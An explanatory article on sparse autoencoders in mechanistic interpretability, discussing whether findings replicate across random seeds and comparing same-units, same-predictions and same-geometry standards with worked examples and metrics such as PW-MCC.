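# When an interpretability finding has replicated: the same features or the same predictions

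## Dictionaries, random seeds and what replication means

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers record the numbers a network produces between input and output, break them into parts, and try to work out what each part stands for. In language models, which are networks that predict text, they have found parts that are active on percent signs, adverbs of frequency and legal citations. Many researchers hope these parts will let people predict and correct a network's behaviour better than they could from its outputs alone.

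Interpretability findings, like other empirical findings, should be repeatable, but it can be unclear whether a repetition has succeeded. Suppose a researcher analyses one network twice, changing only the random numbers from which the analysis starts. Both analyses account for the network's activity equally well, but they divide it into different parts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, analysed a layer of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B in this way and found only 30 percent of the parts in both runs. One reader will call that a failed replication, while another will reply that the finding was the account as a whole and that nobody should have expected the parts to recur. Who is right depends on how researchers obtain the parts and what they mean by repeating the work.

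### From activations to a dictionary

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, it computes a list of numbers at every layer, called an activation vector. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that is still a common test subject, the vector has 768 entries, so one can picture it as a point in 768-dimensional space.

A neuron, meaning a single entry in such a list, sometimes stands for one thing. But Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, observe that such neurons seem rare in large language models, where a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They explain this by superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap somewhat. They trained toy networks to store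 five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90 percent of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger spaces have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones. If it does, the units to look for are directions, and there are more of them than there are neurons.

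A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find such directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a code z, usually a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder turns the code back into an approximation of x. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard version, which in slightly shortened notation reads:

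z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each position in the code is a latent. A latent has one row of E, which determines when it fires, and one column of D, the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The columns of D together form the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) reserve "latent" for the learned unit and distinguish it from a feature of the data. The distinction matters because a latent may capture a feature badly or not at all. Their SAEs for GPT-2 small had between 768 and 98,304 latents, of which only 35 to 44 were active on an average token.

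Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make a loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the sizes of the latent activations, multiplied by λ, a number the researcher picks. Ideally, the second term would penalise the number of active latents, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this number has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so it cannot guide training. The sum is a substitute that also pulls all activations towards zero, including those that were already correct.

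The TopK variant that Gao and colleagues adopted drops the penalty and trains on reconstruction error alone. Its encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. If four latents have pre-activation values of 0.9, 0.1, −0.3 and 0.6, a ReLU encoder outputs 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0.6, while a TopK encoder with k = 2 outputs 0.9, 0, 0 and 0.6.

Neither version of the loss includes a term for meaning, so two dictionaries with the same reconstruction error and sparsity score equally well in training. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to the loss having many local optima. The seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices such as its initial weights, can change which optimum the run reaches.

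Calling two SAEs "equally good" also requires a measure of quality. A common test is to replace the original activation with the reconstruction and run the rest of the network. When Gao and colleagues did this in GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million latents, they recovered 98.2 percent of the performance lost by setting the activations to zero, but the patched network predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. Two SAEs could recover the same percentage of lost performance and still differ noticeably in the training compute they correspond to.

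### How a latent gets its label

The directions that training produces have no names. To name a latent, researchers look at the texts on which it fires. Because there may be millions of latents, they now use language models for most of this work. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of text through the network and recorded where each latent fired. They then showed an explainer model 40 short passages per latent, with the activating tokens marked, and asked for a brief description. A scorer model then received the description, without the activations, and had to distinguish passages on which the latent fires from passages on which it does not. For one latent, which fired on phrases such as "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", the explainer's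 description was prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often with the sense of a return or reversal.

The choice of passages affects the labels. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the strongest examples tends to produce labels that are precise but too narrow, whereas sampling evenly across all activation strengths can produce labels so broad that they miss what the latent responds to. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines the two approaches, using up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quarter of the activation range. Two language models write descriptions and test each other's. The text from which the passages are drawn also matters. In one large SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B, about 15 percent of the latents never fired in 10 million tokens of text, so there was nothing to label them from. On text closer to the SAE's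 training data, that share fell to about 1 percent.

Researchers can also label a latent from its effects. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) contrasts methods that start from the activating inputs with methods that list the words whose scores the decoder direction raises most. The two approaches need not agree. Paulo and colleagues report a latent that made the model produce words about reputation, although they could find no simple description of the inputs that activated it.

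A label is a hypothesis based on a sample, so two people can label the same unit differently without either making a mistake. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a set of translation examples in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that fires on all of them could be a "doctor" neuron or a "male" neuron. Both labels predict its activity perfectly on these examples, but they make different predictions for a sentence about a man who is not a doctor.

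### Four ways to repeat an analysis

When interpretability researchers say that they repeated an analysis, they may mean any of the following.

| Repetition | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | network, texts, method, seed | nothing |
| New seed | network, texts, method | the random choices in training the SAE |
| Another method | network, texts | the way of building the dictionary |
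| Another network | the texts and method, at most | the network under study |

General scientific terms cover these cases unevenly. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions. It defines replicability as getting consistent results across studies of the same question, each with its own data. It uses generalizability for results that hold in other contexts or populations.

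A rerun tests reproducibility, and we can often expect the numbers to agree almost to the last digit. A new seed fits neither definition well. It brings no new data, so it is not a replication in the National Academies' sense, but the researcher has changed a condition on purpose, so a different outcome does not indicate faulty code. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), which came out of a programme at the NeurIPS conference, offers a closer category, calling work "robust" if the conclusion survives a different analysis of the same data. This category fits a change of method well but a change of seed only loosely. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid the problem by using their own term, "run-to-run feature consistency", for the case where only the randomness of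 training varies.

Whether a result from a second network counts as replication depends on the claim. "Layer 8 of GPT-2 small has a latent for percent signs" is a claim about one network, so finding such a latent in another network can show at most that the finding generalizes. If the claim is that networks trained on web text develop such a latent, a second network provides new data on the same claim.

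Usage in other fields adds to the confusion. *Stability is Stable* (2023) explains that in theoretical computer science, an algorithm is replicable if it is very likely to give the same answer on two different samples when its random choices are the same. This test fixes the seed and changes the data, whereas the seed test does the reverse, so a method could pass one and fail the other. The same paper notes that the Association for Computing Machinery has revised its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability", which it had roughly swapped, to bring them closer to those of the National Academies.

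Mixing up the kinds of repetition can lead to wrong conclusions. Balagansky and colleagues had found good matches between latents in neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose then learned from Google DeepMind, which had published the SAEs, that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. They think the good matches probably depended on the shared seed.

The National Academies warn against expecting a plain yes or no from any kind of repetition. Replication can be a matter of degree, and the outcome can depend on the standard applied. For dictionaries, a sensible standard should at least ignore differences that have no effect.

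### Harmless differences between dictionaries

The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary. Shuffling the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns in the same way doesn't change what the SAE computes. Latent 12 in one run therefore has no special relation to latent 12 in the next, and researchers have to pair latents by similarity. Paulo and Belrose use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones). They pair the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors separately, and count a latent as shared if both pairings pick the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

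The scale of a latent can also be arbitrary. A latent that fires with strength 3 and adds a vector of length 1 contributes as much as one that fires with strength 1.5 and adds a vector of length 2. Training could therefore lower the sparsity penalty without making the code any sparser, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder columns to compensate. Researchers usually prevent this by holding every decoder column at length 1, which also removes the ambiguity in scale.

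Song and colleagues treat two dictionaries A and A′ as equivalent if A′ = APD, where P reorders the columns and D multiplies each column by a nonzero number. That number may be negative, so they count a reversed direction as the same direction. This works when coefficients can take either sign. In an ordinary SAE, however, activations cannot be negative, so a latent with its direction reversed would fire on different inputs and would not be equivalent to the original.

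Small differences in wording between labels are also weak evidence that two latents differ. Paulo and Belrose show a pair of latents from two seeds with a similarity of 0.97, where one label describes adverbs that "express" frequency and the other describes adverbs "indicating" it.

### One space, two dictionaries

Some differences survive all this tidying, and three dimensions are enough to show one. Let dictionary A consist of the three coordinate axes, (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). Let dictionary B consist of

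b₁ = (2, −1, 2)/3, b₂ = (2, 2, −1)/3, b₃ = (−1, 2, 2)/3,

and let coefficients be positive or negative. Each vector in B has length 1, because 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. Any two of them are perpendicular; for b₁ and b₂, for instance, the products are 4 − 2 − 2 = 0. B is in fact A turned through 60 degrees about the diagonal (1,1,1). Both dictionaries span the whole space and reconstruct every point in it without error.

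A point's code in B consists of its dot products with B's three vectors. The point (1, 0, 0) has the code (1, 0, 0) in A and (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) in B. Multiplying each of B's vectors by its number in the B code and adding the results gives (4 + 4 + 1, −2 + 4 − 2, 4 − 2 − 2)/9, which is (1, 0, 0).

Linear predictions also agree. A linear predictor multiplies the entries of a code by fixed weights and sums them, and any set of weights for A has an exact counterpart for B. For example, the weights (1, 0, 0) in A and (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) in B both give the first coordinate. At the point (1, 0, 0), the sum in B is 4/9 + 4/9 + 1/9 = 1. Similarly, Elhage and colleagues note that applying an invertible transformation to a network's word embeddings (the vectors that stand for words) and undoing it in the weights that follow gives an identical model with entirely different axes.

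Every cosine between a latent's vector in A and one in B is 2/3 or 1/3 in absolute value, so the best pairing averages 2/3, and a threshold of 0.7 finds no shared latents. All three latents would pass at 0.4, the cutoff Leask and colleagues used when they compared SAEs of different sizes for Gemma 2 2B. The cosines are this high because the example has so few dimensions. In 1,024 dimensions, one can choose two sets of perpendicular axes such that no cosine between them exceeds 1/32 in absolute value, and everything said here about reconstruction and prediction would still hold.

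The labels would differ too. Suppose the three coordinates measure how French, how legal and how full of digits a passage is. A's latents then get the labels "French", "legal" and "digits". The coefficient of b₁ is (2 × French − legal + 2 × digits)/3. It is 2/3 for a passage that is only French and 4/3 for one that is French and full of digits, so a labeller who looks at the strongest examples will label b₁ something like "French timetables". The coefficients are signed only for convenience, and an SAE with six latents, one for each direction and one for its opposite, could do the same with activations that never fall below zero. A and B do differ in sparsity, but neither is sparser for every point. The point (1,0,0) needs one active latent in A and three in B, while a point along b₁ needs three in A and one in B.

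Whether a second analysis replicates the first depends on which of three standards is used. The same-units standard requires the second analysis to return the same latents, apart from order and scale. The same-predictions standard requires both descriptions to predict equally accurately on a stated set of inputs, interventions and outputs. The same-geometry standard requires both descriptions to place the inputs at the same distances and angles from one another, whichever directions serve as axes.

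B fails on units but passes on geometry, because a rotation preserves distances and angles. It also passes on predictions for every linear readout, but the interventions to include must be chosen carefully. For example, switching off the first latent at the point (1, 0, 0) leaves (0, 0, 0) in A and (5/9, 2/9, −4/9) in B.

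## The case for requiring the same units

Supporters of the same-units standard want to steer, delete and catalogue individual latents, and some hope eventually to list every feature a network has. An instruction that refers to a latent is useful only to someone with the same latents, because switching off "the first latent" has different effects in dictionaries A and B.

### A complete list of features

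The most ambitious use for such a list is in AI safety. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, wants researchers to be able to support claims like "a model will never lie". Machine learning results are usually averages over a distribution of inputs, but this claim covers every input, including ones unlike anything in training, so ordinary testing can't settle it. Olah suggests that with a complete set of features, researchers might check every feature instead of every input, though he calls the idea vague and highly speculative. He also raises the possibility of a "periodic table" of features that recur across models, which would let work on one model carry over to the next.

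Both uses need a list that does not depend on the seed. Suppose a researcher searches a whole dictionary, finds no latent for deception, and concludes that the network has no such feature. If another seed then produces a deception latent, that conclusion no longer holds. Paulo and Belrose therefore think that both uses require a unique, objective decomposition of the network.

Leask and colleagues call the units on such a list canonical if they are unique, with no alternative versions; complete, covering all the necessary features; and atomic, meaning they can't be divided into smaller units. They also give reasons to doubt that SAEs find such units. An SAE with 1,536 latents had one for "make sure", while the closest latents in an SAE half that size had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it, so the smaller list was incomplete. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that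 included scientists, famous people and Germany, so it was not atomic.

Agreement between seeds tests only whether the list of features is unique. Two runs could return identical lists that both lack half the features. Song and colleagues reply that the list must first be somewhat stable, because it makes little sense to ask whether it is complete or atomic while its contents still change from run to run.

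### Work that depends on individual latents

Song and colleagues also make an argument that does not require a complete list. Researchers already use single latents to study and control models. They steer a model towards some behaviour by adding a latent's direction to the activations, and they ablate a latent by switching it off to see what changes. Some suppress latents to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge or to remove biases. All of this assumes that the chosen latent is well defined. If it vanishes when the seed changes, Song and colleagues argue, the results may be "seed-dependent artifacts". They make the same argument about circuits, because a diagram of how features interact is hard to check if its features change from run to run.

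*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of their paper, puts more weight on shared catalogues. Labelling a dictionary takes a lot of work, and researchers can reuse the labels on a retrained SAE only if they can match its latents to the old ones. Catalogues are also harder to trust when the training data are private, because outsiders cannot check the labels against the text. But a latent that turns up in run after run is more likely to reflect a pattern in the data than an accident of initialisation.

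The strength of this argument depends on what the researchers claim. Suppose a team adds one latent's decoder direction to the activations and the model starts writing about reputation. Anyone with the saved vector can repeat that experiment, whether or not another seed would have found the vector. The seed matters if the team claims that the network *has* a reputation unit, or that ablating the latent shows how the network behaves without the concept. Nobody could repeat an ablation of "French" with dictionary B, because no single latent in B represents it.

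Song and colleagues accept that in a one-off study with a fixed SAE design, it can make more sense to use the computing budget for longer training or a wider search over settings than for a second seed. They still think the paper should list the missing check as a limitation.

### From exact agreement to a score

Song and colleagues' name for the relation A′ = APD is strong feature consistency. Written column by column, it requires that

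aᵢ = λᵢ a′σ(i), with λᵢ ≠ 0,

where σ assigns each latent in A its own partner in A′. Each direction in one dictionary must lie along the same line as its partner in the other. The columns (0, 2, 0), (0, 0, −1) and (5, 0, 0) are strongly consistent with the three coordinate axes. Dictionary B is not, because none of its vectors lies along an axis. Uniqueness theorems guarantee strong consistency under certain assumptions about sparsity and data, but SAEs trained on real activations never match exactly, so researchers need a measure of how close they come.

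Song and colleagues propose the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries with n latents each,

PW-MCC(A, A′) = (1/n) · max over σ of Σᵢ |aᵢ · a′σ(i)| / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖a′σ(i)‖)

The fraction is the absolute cosine similarity of two decoder directions. Dividing by their lengths removes differences in scale, taking the absolute value removes differences in sign, and taking the maximum over all one-to-one pairings removes differences in order. A score of 1 means strong feature consistency.

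Finding the pairing with the highest average similarity is hard because there are so many to compare. Two sets of three latents can be paired in six ways, but two sets of twenty can be paired in more than 10¹⁸. Repeatedly matching the two most similar latents that remain is fast but can miss the best pairing. Suppose latent p has a similarity of 0.9 with r and 0.8 with s, while q has 0.8 with r and 0.1 with s. Matching p with r first leaves q with s, for an average of 0.5, whereas matching p with s and q with r gives an average of 0.8. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without checking every one.

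1. Subtract every similarity from 1 to get a cost. The costs are 0.1 and 0.2 for p, and 0.2 and 0.9 for q.
2. Subtract the smallest cost in each row from that whole row. This leaves 0 and 0.1 for p, and 0 and 0.7 for q.
3. Do the same for each column. This leaves 0 and 0 for p, and 0 and 0.6 for q.
4. Look for a one-to-one pairing that uses only zeros. Here it is p–s and q–r. If there is none, adjust the rows and columns further until one appears.

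The subtractions don't change which pairing is best, because every complete pairing uses exactly one entry from each row and each column. Subtracting the same amount from a whole row therefore lowers the total of every pairing equally. The running time grows with the cube of n. Song and colleagues needed a few hours on an ordinary multi-core processor for dictionaries of 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B.

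For the three-axis example, the absolute cosines are:

| Dictionary A | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| legal | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| digits | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Pairing along the diagonal gives the highest possible average, 2/3, so that is the PW-MCC. But pairing French with b₂, legal with b₃ and digits with b₁ gives the same average. The score is well defined even though there is no fact about which latent in B corresponds to "French".

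### Averages, thresholds and nearest neighbours

Two dictionaries can have the same average similarity to A but differ greatly in what they can represent. Let dictionary C consist of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0)/√2. It contains two of A's latents exactly, and its third vector is perpendicular to the digits axis, so its PW-MCC with A is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, also 2/3. Yet C cannot represent digits at all, while B reconstructs every point perfectly.

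Paulo and Belrose's shared-latent rule separates the two cases. If each latent's encoder vector points the same way as its decoder vector, A shares two of its three latents with C and none with B. The rule is stricter than PW-MCC because it also looks at the encoder and gives no partial credit. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) separately reports the rule's first condition, that the encoder and decoder matchings pick the same partner, as encoder-decoder agreement. A and B can have full agreement, if ties are broken the same way in both matchings, and still share no latents. Song and colleagues report a PW-MCC of about 0.80, and Paulo and Belrose report a shared fraction of 42 percent, both for SAEs for Pythia-160M, a small language model. The two numbers are on different scales, so the gap between them does not by itself mean that the findings conflict.

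A simpler method drops the one-to-one requirement and matches each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary. In the example with p and q, both would match r, for an average of 0.85, and the average would not show that s had no counterpart. Leask and colleagues had a good reason to use nearest neighbours, since they were comparing SAEs of different sizes, where a one-to-one matching must leave some latents without a partner. For SAEs of equal size, Paulo and Belrose prefer the Hungarian matching on principle but found that the choice hardly changed the fraction of shared latents.

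One-to-one matching has more trouble when a latent splits. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) consider a latent that splits into two in another run, each firing on some of the original's inputs. If the two carry 64 and 36 percent of the original's energy (its average squared activation), their activation patterns have similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 with the original, the square roots of those shares. One-to-one matching can pair the original with only one of them. Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport, which moves energy from one dictionary to the other at the lowest total transport cost and can send 64 percent to one latent and 36 percent to the other.

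They also prove that two latents can have the same decoder direction and never fire together, or fire in perfect proportion and have perpendicular decoder directions. PW-MCC compares only directions, so it would give the first pair a 1 and the second a 0.

### Can two different dictionaries both be correct?

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) argue in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that mechanistic interpretability assumes a network has a true mechanism and tries to uncover it, so if two SAEs yield different candidate mechanisms, "they surely cannot both be correct". They call identifiability a "bare minimum" requirement for certain applications. Their definition is more demanding than strong feature consistency because it requires independent runs to give nearly the same codes as well as nearly the same dictionary, up to order and sign.

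The claim is right when the candidates disagree about cause and effect. Suppose a later layer determines whether the model answers in French. One researcher thinks this layer reads only the French coordinate, and another thinks it reads only the digits coordinate. They can test this by changing the digits coordinate while holding the other two fixed. The first researcher is wrong if this changes whether the model answers in French for any input, and the second is wrong if it never does.

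Suppose the layer does read only the French coordinate. A researcher using dictionary A reports one cause, while a researcher using dictionary B reports three, weighted 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3. Both reports are correct, although they look like rival mechanisms. They describe one structure in two coordinate systems, so they give the same output for every activation vector and every possible change to it.

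Nelson and colleagues' proof that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes contains a case like this. It uses a dictionary with two pairs of directions for the same plane. One pair is (1, 0) and (0, 1). The other is (1, κ) and (κ, 1), scaled to length 1, with κ between 0 and 1. If κ is 1/2, the point (1, 1) has the code (1, 1) in the first pair and about (0.75, 0.75) in the second. Both codes use two latents and reconstruct the point exactly. Two SAEs could therefore have identical dictionaries, and a PW-MCC of 1, while different latents fire on the same point. The proof is valid, but it is hard to see what would make either code incorrect.

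Two different lists can also both be correct when one is finer than the other. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, because it then needs only one active latent per picture. For a blue square, the small SAE would activate "blue" and "square", while the larger one would activate only "blue square".

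Two different coordinate systems conflict only if the network treats some directions specially. For instance, if the next layer set negative values of each of A's coordinates to zero, A's axes would be special to the network, and it would be wrong to say the same of b₁. "They cannot both be correct" therefore depends on a further premise about the layer in question, which disagreement between two SAEs does not establish.

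Nelson and colleagues also argue that if runs agree poorly with each other, they must agree poorly with any ground truth. This follows if there is one true dictionary and the SAEs are the same size as it, since two dictionaries that are both close to the truth are close to each other. It can fail when an SAE has more latents than there are true features. In one of Song and colleagues' synthetic tests, the data contained 80 true features and each SAE had 160 latents. The 80 latents that best matched the true features had an average similarity to them of 0.95, but the PW-MCC between runs, which averages over all 160 latents, was only 0.77. Several latents could match the same true feature about equally well, and different runs learned different ones.

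### What the supporters concede

Song and colleagues say that consistency between runs is no substitute for faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects what the network computes. Runs can agree because they share a bias. In the example with coloured shapes, training for sparsity rewards the nine combinations whatever the seed, so two large SAEs could match perfectly even if the network handled colour and shape separately.

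They also warn that consistency scores may favour frequent features over rare ones. Features for minority groups, low-resource languages or infrequent behaviours may recur less reliably, and researchers may then overlook them. In one comparison of two TopK SAEs, matched latents in the rarest group had an average similarity of 0.51, against 0.96 in the most frequent group. This is a problem for researchers who hope to list every feature. A model may rarely lie in the texts used to train an SAE, so a latent for lying could fail a strict same-units test.

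Failure to recur also doesn't show that a latent is noise. Paulo and Belrose describe a latent that fires on definite articles and other words common in legal and formal language. Its description scored 0.91 out of 1 on a test of how well the description picks out passages where the latent fires. The latent's partner in the other run had a similarity of 0.27 to it and seemed to respond to punctuation and short linking words.

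Song and colleagues compared vectors partly because doing so is tractable. They call agreement between vectors a first step and say researchers should still develop broader notions, including functional equivalence, where different vectors achieve similar outcomes.

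## The case for requiring only the same predictions

Supporters of the same-predictions standard require only functional equivalence. Researchers analyse a network to predict or change its behaviour. If a second dictionary lets them predict outputs, identify French passages and remove the French coordinate as well as the first did, they lose nothing by switching. On this view, the finding was that researchers can do these things, and the labels were only one way of recording it. Dictionary B has no "French" latent, but researchers can still calculate the French coordinate from three coefficients.

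### Many good models of the same data

Statisticians had the same problem with much simpler models. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called it the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one incident. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a linear regression. Many of these equations usually have an error within 1 percent of the lowest, but they imply that different variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data, changing only the random initial weights. The runs reached 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, each giving a different picture of the data.

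Comparing such models variable by variable can hide a stable result. The statisticians Diaconis and Efron had looked for the variables that predicted survival in 155 hepatitis patients. They resampled the data 500 times and found that none of the four variables from an earlier analysis appeared in more than 60 percent of the samples, so they concluded that nobody should take the four too seriously. Breiman then found that two variables, numbers 12 and 17, were highly correlated, and that either one alone gave nearly all the predictive accuracy. Once a procedure has picked one, adding the other improves its predictions little, so neither can appear very often. But in the ten samples for which Diaconis and Efron listed the variables, one or the other appeared seven times. Two latents that carry much the same information could likewise alternate across seeds, so that each looks unstable even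 though the information is present nearly every time.

Breiman valued accuracy partly because accurate models give more reliable information about how the data arose. But he did not treat them all as equally good guides to the mechanism, and he thought the problem needed serious attention. His variables were also existing measurements, whereas an SAE makes its own. Nobody could rerun a patient's illness with a different value of variable 12. Interpretability researchers can change an activation and run the network again, which lets them choose between some equally accurate explanations where Breiman could not.

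Models that perform about equally well can also differ dramatically in their predictions for single data points, as *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) notes. The paper defines the Rashomon set as all the models of a given type that perform about as well as the best ones. For some simple types, such as decision trees, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) reports that researchers can now list or represent the whole set. Retraining an SAE with new seeds samples only a few models from its Rashomon set.

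### Two bettors, two patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argued for accepting two different descriptions of the same data. He counts a pattern as real if it can be described more briefly than by a point-by-point list. He pictures 900 black and white dots that form regular bars, with some random errors. Jones and Brown bet on what comes next in a series like this. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a more complicated pattern that fails only about 5 percent of the time. Both get rich if they allow for their error rates when choosing odds. Brown wins a larger share of bets, but Jones calculates less and can place more. Dennett sees no need to say that either has the wrong pattern.

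The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival accounts of a person's beliefs to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which never conflict because every reading on one has a counterpart on the other. Dictionaries A and B are related in the same way. Dennett makes the stronger claim that two accounts can make different predictions in particular cases, even important ones, and still both predict well in the long run. There may then be no deeper fact that makes one of them correct.

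Dennett grants that a closer look at the moments before a person acts would favour one account over the other, but looking that closely means describing mechanisms instead of beliefs. The analogy with dictionaries fails here because interpretability researchers already study mechanisms. When two dictionaries lead to different forecasts for some input, researchers can run the network on it and see which forecast was right.

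Dennett's demand for a short description does carry over. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per input, by having a latent for every possible point. Such an SAE would reveal no structure. Dennett rejects the similar trick of giving every possible picture its own name, because the names would have to be as long as the point-by-point lists. A second dictionary should therefore match the first one's predictions at a similar size and sparsity.

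### Choosing a dictionary for the job

Some SAE researchers have reached related conclusions from their own experiments. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space. They describe feature discovery as a search for useful ways to divide that space into categories, which can be divided further. Leask and colleagues recommend trying SAEs of several widths and keeping the one that best suits the task. They mention earlier work in which a large SAE had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. That detail may be necessary for studying how a model handles chemistry but not for sorting documents by subject.

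Neither paper shows that matching predictions is enough for replication. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and their methods do not determine which width to use for a given task. But if a dictionary is a tool, it makes sense to judge a second one by whether it does the same job. A dictionary for steering then replicates if the second one steers as well as the original, regardless of how well it works for unlearning.

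### What has to match

"Equally good predictions" means little until researchers say what they are predicting. They need to fix the inputs X, such as a sample of web text; a list I of interventions, including "change nothing"; the output to predict, such as next-token probabilities; and a tolerance ε. Let E₁(i) and E₂(i) be the average errors of two descriptions over X under intervention i. The descriptions are predictively equivalent if

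|E₁(i) − E₂(i)| ≤ ε for every i in I.

This test compares average errors, so two bettors could pass while disagreeing about individual dots. A stricter version requires their forecasts to lie within ε of each other for every input. Dictionaries A and B pass it even when ε is zero, because their linear predictors match.

The interventions should be defined without reference to either dictionary, which rules out "switch off the first latent". "Set the French coordinate to zero" is the same instruction in A and B. A user of A changes one coefficient, a user of B subtracts 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 of the French value from the three coefficients, and both arrive at the same activation. Replacing a word in the text, or copying an activation from another text, would also not depend on the dictionary.

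### Four grades of equivalence

Equal reconstruction error is the weakest grade. Suppose that all activations lie on the first axis of a three-dimensional space. One SAE has the decoder directions (1/2, √3/2, 0) and (1/2, −√3/2, 0), and another has (1/2, 0, √3/2) and (1/2, 0, −√3/2). For the point (1, 0, 0), each SAE activates both latents with strength 1, and the unwanted coordinates cancel, so both reconstruct the point perfectly. Yet the cosine between any direction in one SAE and any direction in the other is only 1/4. (Points on the negative side need two more latents in each SAE, with the opposite directions.) *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* proves that one can make these cosines arbitrarily small without losing accuracy.

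The second grade is equal next-token loss. This loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct next token. Researchers measure how much it rises when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and often report the result as loss recovered, which *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines as

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_orig) / (L_zero − L_orig).

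L_orig is the loss of the untouched network, L_SAE is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and L_zero is the loss when the activation is all zeros. Suppose L_orig is 3.0 and L_zero is 13.0. An SAE with a loss of 3.2 recovers 1 − 0.2/10, or 98 percent, and one with a loss of 3.4 recovers 96 percent. The second SAE adds twice as much loss as the first, though their scores differ by only two points. It lowers the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token by 33 percent, against 18 percent for the first. Gao and colleagues criticise the score because zeroing the activation is so destructive that even a very poor reconstruction can look good. If L_zero were 5.0, the same two SAEs would score 90 and 80 percent. Because the score depends so much on L_zero, it is safer to set the tolerance on the loss itself.

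Two SAEs can raise a network's loss equally but change its later activations by different amounts. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) compared two SAEs for GPT-2 small that both raised the loss by about 0.145. They had trained an ordinary SAE to reconstruct activations and an "end-to-end" SAE to preserve the network's output probabilities. The end-to-end SAE needed only 27.5 active latents per token, against 69.4 for the ordinary one, but activations in later layers differed much more from the originals. The network was apparently computing similar outputs in a different way. End-to-end SAEs trained with different seeds also learned quite different features, while ordinary SAEs learned similar ones. When Braun and colleagues added a penalty for changing later activations, the end-to-end features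 became similar across seeds. If the outputs to predict include those later activations, equal loss is not enough to make two end-to-end SAEs equivalent.

For the third grade, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to detect a known property from the code. Gao and colleagues used 61 yes-or-no tasks and recorded the best single latent for each. A one-latent probe partly tests whether A and B have the same units. Suppose that French, legal and digits are each 0 or 1, with all eight combinations equally common. One latent in A detects French passages without error, while the best single latent in B is right 75 percent of the time. With two latents, B is perfect too, because the coefficients of b₁ and b₂ add up to (4 × French + legal + digits)/3, which is at least 4/3 for every French passage and at most 2/3 for every other passage.

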